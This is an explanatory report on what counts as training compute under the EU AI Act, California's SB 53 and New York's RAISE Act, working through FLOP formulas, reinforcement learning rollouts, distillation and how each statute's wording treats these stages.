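# What counts as training compute in the legal definitions of frontier AI models

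## What is training compute, and why do laws count it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York use this total to decide which models come under their rules for the most powerful AI systems. The EU's compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). California's and New York's are ten times higher, at 10^26.

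The practical problem is deciding which compute to count. Suppose two companies release models that score equally well on every test. Company A trained a large model on an enormous body of text in one run that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Company B trained a smaller model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP. It then used another 4 × 10^24 FLOP to have other models write practice problems, have its own model attempt them repeatedly, and train its model to imitate a larger one the company had built earlier. Company A is over the European threshold however the rules are read. Company B is under it if only the first run counts, but over it if the later work counts too. If training the larger model also counts, Company B may be far over.

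Something similar has happened within a single company. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, including coding and search. Yet GPT-4.5 very likely took more compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If so, ranking the two models by training compute would put them in the wrong order of capability.

### Counting the operations

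A language model consists mostly of parameters, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's output. The model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the computer runs text through the parameters, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In a backward pass, the computer starts from the error in that prediction and works back through the model layer by layer to calculate how much to raise or lower each parameter.

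Both passes have a roughly fixed price. Going forward, the computer uses each parameter about once per token, in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass costs about 2 operations per parameter per token. Going backward costs about 4, because the computer has two sets of quantities to calculate: the corrections to the parameters themselves, and the error signal that it hands down to the layer below. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, use the resulting approximation, which is standard in the field. For a model with N parameters that trains on T tokens:

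training compute ≈ 6 × N × T

Running the model without training it costs only the forward part, 2 × N × T.

A recent Chinese model makes a good worked example. According to its developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters sit in separate blocks and only a few blocks switch on for any given token. About 49 billion parameters are active at a time, and N in the formula stands for those. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 33 trillion tokens. So:

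6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 3% below the European threshold, without counting the later training stages. Someone who mistakenly counted all 1.6 trillion parameters would get about 3.2 × 10^26, which is above both the European and American thresholds.

The formula gives an estimate that leaves out smaller items. *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, recommends accepting approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. An error of that size is harmless for most models, but it would be enough to change which side of the threshold V4-Pro falls on. A larger source of disagreement is which tokens to count in T. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, plots its own total beside those of rival models and warns that the totals don't all cover the same training stages.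 Its own total leaves out reinforcement learning.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. One law-review article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP). At that speed, about a thousand A100s would take a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

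### How developers build a reasoning model

A reasoning model is trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, built one in its Olmo 3 family, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) describes its development stage by stage. Commercial developers go through the stages in much the same order.

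In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large dataset. The 33 trillion tokens mentioned above were used in this stage. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant. Many developers end this stage with mid-training, in which the model keeps predicting the next token on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. DeepSeek used mid-training to add material on carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools. Some people count mid-training as part of pre-training, while others treat it as a separate stage that follows.

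Post-training is all training of the same model after pre-training, and it usually starts with fine-tuning. The developer trains the model on example prompts with good answers, which for a reasoning model include long worked solutions. The arithmetic per token is the same as in pre-training, but the dataset is far smaller. The Olmo team followed this with preference optimization, a short stage that trains the model to favour the better of two answers.

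In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts at a problem, called rollouts. A scorer grades them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. For mathematics and code, the scorer can be a simple program that checks the answer or runs tests. For work that no program can check, such as an essay, developers use a separate model, called a reward model, to score rollouts. For V4, DeepSeek instead used the model it was training to grade rollouts against written rubrics, and trained it to grade better at the same time.

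Reinforcement learning takes more computation per token, because the model has to write each rollout before it can learn from it. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) puts the total at 8 operations per parameter per token, 2 for writing and 6 for training. For a model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters, about 760 billion tokens of reinforcement learning would use up the remaining 3% and bring the total to 10^25 operations. For comparison, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 trained on about 18.7 billion tokens in reinforcement learning, with rollouts that averaged more than 10,000 tokens each.

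Generating rollouts is also inference, which means running a model to produce output, as when it answers customers. Morrison and colleagues describe the rollout half of reinforcement learning as functionally identical to large-scale inference. The overlap matters legally because none of the current threshold regimes attaches a duty to inference, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of these regimes.

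A developer cannot simply swap compute in one training stage for compute in another. Shen and colleagues note that reinforcement learning on a language model always starts from a pre-trained one, since a model with random parameters would almost never produce an attempt worth rewarding. They trained small models on chess, where they could vary both stages using little compute. Models with longer pre-training improved faster under reinforcement learning, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. The value of an operation in one stage therefore depends on the training that came before it, which a single total for all stages does not show.

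The other two ingredients, synthetic data and distillation, can enter training at almost any point. Synthetic data is training data that an AI model generates, such as worked solutions for fine-tuning or whole tasks for reinforcement learning. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the code-editor company Cursor, describes one way to generate reinforcement learning tasks. Cursor gives an AI agent a working program with a large set of tests and has it delete one feature while leaving the rest intact. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests supply the score. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rather than pre-training Composer 2.5 from scratch. That makes Cursor a downstream modifier, meaning a company that further trains a model made by another company.

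Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. In the classic form, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry much more information than the single token that actually came next. Many people also use the word for training a student on text the teacher wrote, so distillation is not clearly distinct from training on synthetic data.

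DeepSeek's recipe for V4 combines nearly all of these steps. The company first trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then had a single student model generate its own text and trained it to match the probabilities that more than ten of the specialists assigned to that text. This distillation replaced the joint reinforcement learning stage in DeepSeek's previous recipe. Much of the reinforcement learning behind the released model was therefore done on the specialists, and a count of the student's training compute alone would leave it out.

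### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers wanted to put duties on models that might cause large-scale harm, but nobody can directly measure that potential before a model exists. They used compute as a substitute because of scaling laws, which are empirical curves relating the compute used to train a model to its loss, the amount of error in its predictions. As developers add compute, along with the parameters and data to use it, loss falls smoothly and predictably, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. These curves are the main reason to think that a FLOP threshold separates more capable models from less capable ones.

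Training compute is more closely linked to loss than to any particular skill. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an almost correct answer. Either way, training compute gives a fair idea of a model's general ability but is a poor guide to whether it can do a specific dangerous task.

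Lawmakers also had a practical reason to count compute. The developer chooses N and T before training starts, so it can calculate 6 × N × T in advance, whereas capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests and risk estimates are better proxies for danger, but argue that a first filter has to work early and at low cost, which those measures can't yet do. Compute also tracks the cost of training. A developer that passes 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP has spent millions of dollars on chips, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms without a separate exemption.

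Heim and Koessler list two more advantages, and both look weaker now than they did in 2024. One is that compute is hard to game, since a developer that uses less of it will generally end up with a weaker model. That argument assumes a fixed architecture and training method, and distillation changes the method. The other is that outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out the chips, could verify the total. They could, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on companies' self-reported figures, and that none had set up an independent technical check.

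Critics also object that any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Researchers have estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every nine months, so a model below the threshold today may match one that was above it two years ago. For this reason, *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal analysis, doubts that definitions based on FLOP can last. Heim and Koessler would address the problem by using the threshold only to select models for closer review, choosing safety measures with other tests, and updating the number. That is a reasonable defence, and the Frontier Model Forum likewise treats compute as a stand-in until better measures mature. But even a rough filter requires every developer to count the same kinds of compute.

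### The two lines

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk, so its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The law-firm note *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider can contest the presumption by showing, based on the model's capabilities, that it does not pose systemic risk.

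California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information about it and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties at the same threshold.

The higher figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. By mid-2025 it had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which falls between the two thresholds, and that training xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26, which exceeds both.

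When officials were choosing these thresholds, the choice of what to count made little difference to the total. Epoch AI, in an essay written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, says pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU act was being drafted. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training in the usual case, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. They recommended counting only pre-training, partly because the rest was too small to be worth measuring, and this was sensible given the evidence in 2024.

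According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of OpenAI's progress between GPT-1 and GPT-4 came from scaling up pre-training about a millionfold. From late 2024, the leading companies began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning on top of an existing base model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. It also estimated, roughly and from limited data, that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training.

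On that estimate, a company could match a model pre-trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP using one pre-trained with only 5 × 10^24, half the European threshold. If it then used 6 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold, and the model's legal status would depend on whether both stages count.

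## What do the laws themselves say must be counted?

Every American text that defines a frontier model by compute uses nearly the same phrase. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered any model "trained using" more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, reused the phrase, as did SB 53 and the RAISE Act with small changes. The texts then differ on which training stages count toward the total. EU law has its own wording, based on the word "cumulative".

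That wording can determine whether a model crosses the American threshold. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Pre-training alone leaves the model under the threshold, but the two stages together total 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts it over.

| Text | Status | Line | Wording on what counts | The example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
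| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked January 2025 | Over 10^26 | "trained using"; nothing on later stages | Unclear |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed | Over 10^26 and over $100 million; or fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 and over $10 million | "trained using", with a separate line for fine-tuning | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) (2024) | In force | Over 10^25 | "cumulative"; recital 111 names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | Over, twelve times |
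| California SB 53 (2025) | In force | Over 10^26 | Original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications" | Over |
| New York RAISE Act, as first signed (2025) | Replaced March 2026 | Over 10^26 and over $100 million; or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | "trained using"; cost of the "final training run" only | Unclear |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | In effect from 1 January 2027 | Over 10^26 | Same clause as SB 53 | Over |

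### "Trained using"

In his order, Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies had to report to the federal government. Until the Secretary did so, the threshold was 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when the order was revoked in January 2025.

The order gave no instructions for either figure on whether to count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or data generation. The natural reading is that all training counts, since fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters just as pre-training does. But a company that reported only its pre-training run would still have had a fair defence, because the order did not require it to add later stages, and in 2023 those stages were usually too small to matter.

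SB 1047, as passed, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The bill covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The separate threshold suggests that the drafters did not count fine-tuning toward the 10^26. But they may only have wanted to cover outsiders who fine-tuned somebody else's model, and have assumed that the original developer would include its own fine-tuning in the total anyway.

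If the 10^26 threshold left out fine-tuning, the bill would not have covered the example model, even though it took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total. Its 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training fall below that threshold. Its reinforcement learning exceeds the 3 × 10^25 threshold, but that threshold applied only to work on a model the bill already covered. The bill would still have covered a model that used less compute in total but stopped after 1.01 × 10^26 operations of pre-training.

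### California's counting clause

Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto, and this time the legislature specified which computing counts toward the threshold. The definition is in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. Subdivision (i)(1) sets the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations. Under subdivision (i)(2), that quantity "shall include computing for the original training run and for any subsequent fine-tuning ...". The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks.

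The example model now clearly exceeds the threshold because the legislature explicitly listed reinforcement learning as compute that counts. Most of the remaining doubt is about what a few phrases mean.

The words "shall include" in *California SB 53* (2025) probably set a minimum. The same section uses "means" for complete definitions, such as that of a frontier model, but says the compute total "shall include" the listed stages. California's Supreme Court has long held that "includes" ordinarily broadens a definition. Developers would still have decent arguments that the list is complete. Every item on it is training of the model itself, which suggests that the legislature was not thinking about compute used elsewhere. The act's findings also say that smaller companies' models, and models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then require new legislation. Having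 left those models to a later bill, the legislature probably did not want courts to cover them by counting more kinds of compute.

Even when the list is open, a court can add only compute that the model was "trained using". Compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data might fit that description, but compute used to build an earlier teacher model fits it less well.

The act does not define "material modifications". Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Here those items are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which both change a model's parameters. On that reading, the phrase would cover preference optimization, mid-training and any future method that changes parameters, but not giving a model a search tool or a better prompt. A lawyer could argue that adding a tool also counts, because the act defines an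 AI model broadly as an "engineered or machine-based system". Either reading would give nearly the same compute total, because adding a tool uses almost no compute.

The act also doesn't define how big a change must be to count as "material". Elsewhere, it requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a model, and it lets large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they apply that test. It has no similar provision for "material". The safest course for a developer is to count everything, since the clause covers "any" subsequent fine-tuning, however small.

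The phrase "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" matters when several companies work on one model. Grammatically, "the developer applies" goes with the modifications and not with the original training run. The original run therefore seems to count no matter who carried it out, while later modifications count only if "the developer" made them. Suppose Company A pre-trains an open model with 7 × 10^25 operations, Company B fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25, and Company C trains B's version with another 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but on a literal reading Company C counts only A's run and its own work, which come to 9 × 10^25. The legislature defined "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" but not plain "developer", so it is unclear from the text whether B's share should be included.

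Subdivision (h), which decides who has duties under the act, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, or "initiated the training of" one, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specification in subdivision (i). If Company C had started from a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, the result would be a frontier model at 1.1 × 10^26, but C would have used only 2 × 10^25. Read literally, the subdivision would leave a frontier model that has no frontier developer. An attorney general could answer that the specification in subdivision (i) includes the original run, so that C in effect takes over the earlier compute along with the model. That reading serves the purpose of the act better, but it fits poorly with the words "the person has used".

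The words "intends to use" mean that the duties can apply long before a model passes 10^26. The developer of the example model becomes a frontier developer on the day pre-training starts if it already plans the reinforcement learning. A developer that plans to stop at 9 × 10^25 is outside the definition unless it later decides to add enough training to pass 10^26. A company that plans to train a model but has not started is also outside the definition.

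The drafting here is circular. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so on a strict reading, nobody has "initiated the training of" a frontier model until the total exceeds that threshold. The words "intends to use" would then have no effect. Courts avoid readings that leave words without effect, so they would most likely apply the definition based on the planned total.

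A court interpreting one of these phrases will start with the words of the statute. Where they are unclear, Californian courts turn to legislative history. The findings carry some weight because both houses voted for them. The analyses that committee staff write before a vote can help to show the purpose of a phrase, but they are not binding. For example, a California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 records that amendments narrowed several definitions and gave developers with less than $500 million in revenue a lighter transparency report. The exact count therefore matters less for a small laboratory, which must publish basic facts about its model if it crosses 10^26 but does not need the full safety framework that the act requires of large companies.

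### How New York came to use the same clause

New York's first definition was quite different. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, a frontier model needed more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The act listed no training stages, so its 10^26 threshold had the same ambiguity as the executive order's.

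They did define "compute cost", and they limited it to the "final training run" at average cloud prices. That restriction could have decided whether the act covered the example model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) includes examples for Nvidia's H100 chip, which assume a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and half that speed in practice. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. If an hour costs $2, the example model's pre-training costs about $90 million and its reinforcement learning about $45 million. The total of $135 million is over the $100 million threshold, but neither stage alone is. A developer that treated one stage as the "final training run" could have argued that the model was exempt. The phrase more often means the full-scale training of the released model, as distinct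 from experiments, and under that meaning the model would not have been exempt.

Hochul signed the text but objected in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She also announced that she had agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed these amendments on 27 March 2026. They repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one, with a definition that Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as lifted nearly verbatim from California's.

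The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes clear that reinforcement learning counts toward the total, and it drops the cost test with its awkward phrase "final training run". But it also drops the provision on distillation, the only one in any of these American texts that expressly addressed the teacher model.

New York also copied the weak points of California's law, including the circular definition of a frontier developer. These may matter more in New York, where the amended act bars a large frontier developer from developing a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the state. The developer therefore has to know early whether its planned total passes 10^26. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that developers have 72 hours to disclose an incident in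 New York and 15 days in California. Since New York's legislators changed the deadline but kept the counting clause, they presumably wanted both states to count compute the same way. A California judgment on the clause would not bind a New York court, but it would probably persuade one.

### Europe's cumulative total

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Act defines a floating-point operation but not "cumulative". The word rules out counting one run and ignoring the rest, but it doesn't settle what else counts. Unlike the American texts, Article 51(2) doesn't count integer operations, though this matters little while developers do nearly all their training in floating-point arithmetic.

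Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of the preamble that gives the reasons for the law, explains what "cumulative" means. The total includes computation used before deployment across "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Because the recital introduces these as examples with "such as", reinforcement learning also counts, even though it isn't listed.

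A recital has less legal force than an article. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble is not binding and cannot justify a departure from the provisions themselves. Judges do use recitals to interpret unclear provisions, and "cumulative" is unclear. The recital is most open to challenge on synthetic data. A provider could argue that running a model to write training text is not computation "used for its training", and that a recital cannot change that. The argument would probably fail, because the data exist only to train the model and the legislators named this activity.

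The European Commission has since published its own interpretation in its July 2025 guidelines. It considered an exhaustive list unworkable because methods change so fast. It adopted a general rule that providers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", including in particular any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.

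The general rule in the guidelines differs from the recital in two ways. First, the recital covers only activities "intended to enhance" capabilities, so a provider could plausibly leave out fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse requests for weapon designs. Under the guidelines, that fine-tuning counts because it updates parameters. Second, the recital covers only activities before deployment. The Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life, including any further development by its provider after release, and expects providers to keep tracking its total compute. If a provider releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve it over the following year, the model exceeds the threshold under the Commission's approach. Under the recital's wording, the provider could argue that the later training doesn't count because it happened after deployment.

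The Commission then listed exceptions to its rule. Providers need not count the compute used to train a reward model or a teacher model for distillation, although both surely contribute to what the final model can do. They may also leave out compute used for safety tests, and for research that improves the model only through what it teaches the staff. The exceptions make the total easier to calculate, and the Commission has reserved the right to change them.

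The guidelines also contain a second, narrower total. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, training compute means only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The Commission compares that figure with 10^23 FLOP, its rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. If a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to update parameters and 2 × 10^24 to generate private training data, the narrower total is 9 × 10^24. The cumulative total, which determines whether the model is presumed to pose systemic risk, is 1.1 × 10^25.

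The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has sole power to enforce these parts of the Act, and it has committed to basing its enforcement on the guidelines. In competition law, the Court has held that the Commission cannot depart from its own published rules without good reason, since that could breach equal treatment or legitimate expectations. If the same principle applies here, a provider that follows the guidelines' exceptions in good faith should be fairly safe from a fine, even if the Court later reads "cumulative" more broadly. A provider that counts less compute than the guidelines include takes a bigger risk, because it must persuade the Court that the Commission has gone beyond the Act.

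A mistake in the count also has different consequences in the EU than in California and New York. In the EU, providers can challenge the presumption that follows from crossing the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission has indicated that it will consider how far the total exceeds the threshold when it assesses a challenge. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. In California and New York, the count alone determines whether a model is a frontier model. A model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model however weak it is, and no official can designate a stronger one trained with 9.9 × 10^25. The counting clause therefore matters more in the two states, but their officials have published much less than the Commission about how to apply it.

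No American state appears to have issued anything comparable to the Commission's annex. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's regulator can make rules under the state's act. In California, changes to the definitions go through recommendations to the legislature, so a new counting rule would need a new statute. Until either state acts, developers there must rely on the definition's two sentences and their lawyers' interpretation of them.

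### The position in December 2026

The European Commission does not appear to have revised its guidelines. In late August its download page still offered the text of 18 July 2025, and the AI Act amendments that took effect in July, described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), do not change the 10^25 threshold. Enforcement has begun. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, on 2 August the Commission gained the power to impose fines, and on 24 August its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check what providers declare about their compute. In the United States, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs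 landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes it as modelled on the Californian and New York acts, so their counting clause is the most likely source of its own. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, but a governor's order cannot amend the definition in SB 53. Congress does not seem to have overridden any of these laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order cannot itself repeal a state statute, and in October 2026 the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed all three states' laws as enacted. California's Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations on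 the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect.

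## Does the computing used for reinforcement learning count?

California and New York explicitly count reinforcement learning toward their compute thresholds, and the European wording is broad enough to include it. Reinforcement learning involves generating rollouts, scoring them, discarding some and updating the parameters with the rest, and no legislature has specified which of these steps count. The choice can more than double the total for the same training run, and in one well-known case it would change the total several hundredfold.

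### One round, step by step

Suppose a developer is training a language model with 200 billion active parameters on mathematics problems. In one small round, the model writes four rollouts of 10,000 tokens for each of four problems, or 160,000 tokens in total. A program compares each answer with the known solution. The model solves the first problem every time, fails the second and third every time, and solves the fourth in two of its four attempts.

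Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. If all four rollouts on a problem have the same score, none is better than the average and the algorithm learns nothing from them. It can learn only from the fourth problem. The developer can drop the other twelve rollouts and update the parameters using the remaining four, which contain a quarter of the tokens the model wrote. The updated model then starts the next round.

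Developers drop rollouts for other reasons too. Some keep only the best attempts. Others generate rollouts on one group of chips while updating the model on another, and discard rollouts from versions of the model that are several updates old. Difficult problems tend to produce the most discarded rollouts. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, note that harder tasks generally need more rollouts. They also report that companies feed records of earlier runs into later mid-training, so a developer may still use a discarded rollout.

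### What each part costs

To write a token, the model makes one forward pass, at 2 operations per active parameter. A model with P active parameters that writes G tokens therefore uses 2PG operations. For the update, the computer has to run the selected rollouts through the model again, because the backward pass needs intermediate results that the chips do not keep while the model is writing. That takes a full forward and backward pass, at 6 operations per parameter per token. If a fraction f of the tokens reaches the update, the cost is 6PfG. So:

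reinforcement learning compute ≈ 2PG + 6PfG

In the small round above, writing takes 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP and updating takes 4.8 × 10^16. A full run repeats such rounds many times. Suppose the same model writes 30 trillion tokens over the whole run, and a quarter of them reach the update:

- Generating rollouts: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP
- Updating parameters: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × ¼ × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

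The whole stage takes 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the European threshold of 10^25, although the updates alone fall below it. This is a very large run compared with those developers have published. Its 30 trillion tokens are nearly as many as DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro, and about 1,600 times as many as the Allen Institute used for reinforcement learning on its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model.

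The fraction f determines how much compute a count of updates alone would miss. If every rollout is used in an update (f = 1), the formula gives the 8 operations per parameter per token mentioned earlier, and updates make up three-quarters of the total. At f = ⅓ the two parts are equal, and at f = 1/10 updates are only 23%. Some algorithms train on the same rollouts several times, so f can also exceed 1. At f = 3 updates are 90% of the total, and the dispute over rollouts matters much less.

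Scoring can take very little compute or a great deal. A program that checks an answer or runs tests needs few operations. A reward model with R active parameters has to process every rollout, which adds 2RG operations. In the example, a reward model as large as the model in training would add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and bring the total to 3.3 × 10^25.

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) worked out how compute was split between writing rollouts, scoring them and updating the model when small models learned mathematics. The paper trained a 3-billion-parameter model, first with rule-based scoring and then with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model that scored the steps of its reasoning. In the best runs, updates took about 72% of the compute with rules and about 44% with the reward model. Putting 2 operations for a forward pass and 6 for a full pass into the paper's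 formulas reproduces both figures, and implies that running the reward model took about 40% of the compute and writing the rollouts about 17%. These shares will not hold everywhere, because the reward model was more than twice the size of the model it was scoring, but they show that scoring rollouts can take more compute than writing them.

### The extreme case: AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it ran its neural network on many positions that might arise later in the game and used the results to find a better move than the network's first guess. It then trained the network to predict the better move. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), estimates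 that this search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and the training on that move about 10^11.

Search used 540 operations for every operation of training, so counting only the training updates would include less than 0.2% of the compute. If a developer used 10^26 FLOP to train a general-purpose model in the same proportions, the updates would account for less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP, far below any threshold for frontier models.

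Erben and colleagues would count all of the search, because it produced training examples suited to the network as it stood at that moment. Those examples would have been much less useful for training a different network.

Go is a narrow task, and a language model would need an f of about 1/1,600 to reach the same ratio. But a developer could reach that value by having a model attempt an extremely hard problem a few thousand times and training it on the one attempt that works. A rule that counts only updates would miss nearly all of the compute in this kind of training, which looks like the hardest kind to do without a lot of chips.

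### How the rules treat each part

The table applies the two state laws, the Commission's guidelines and the JRC study's proposed test to the example run. Most entries are interpretations, because only a few of these points have an explicit answer.

| Part of the run | FLOP in the example | California and New York | Commission guidelines | JRC study's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating parameters | 9 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
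| Writing rollouts that reach the update | 3 × 10^24 | Probably counts | Counts | Counts |
| Writing rollouts that the developer discards | 9 × 10^24 | Probably counts | Probably counts | Probably does not count |
| Running a reward model of the same size | 1.2 × 10^25 | Probably counts | Unclear, probably counts | Counts |
| Training the reward model | Depends on its training data | Unclear | Does not count | Does not count |

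### California and New York

The California Legislature included computing "for" any subsequent reinforcement learning in the total, and the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act uses the same words. Neither act defines reinforcement learning. In ordinary English, computing "for" an activity includes any computing needed to do it, and reinforcement learning on a language model requires attempts to learn from. This reading also covers discarded rollouts, because in the small round above, the developer had to generate all sixteen rollouts to find out which four were useful.

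A developer could argue for a narrower reading that excludes the computing used to generate rollouts. Everything on the statute's list seems to change the model, but generating a rollout does not; only the update that follows does. The developer could add that generating rollouts is inference, for which neither act imposes a duty.

The broader reading, which counts the forward passes that produce training material, is stronger. The legislatures named the whole activity of training, when they could have named only the step that changes the parameters. The comparison with inference is also weak because, although producing training material takes the same arithmetic as answering a customer, the statutes classify computing by its purpose.

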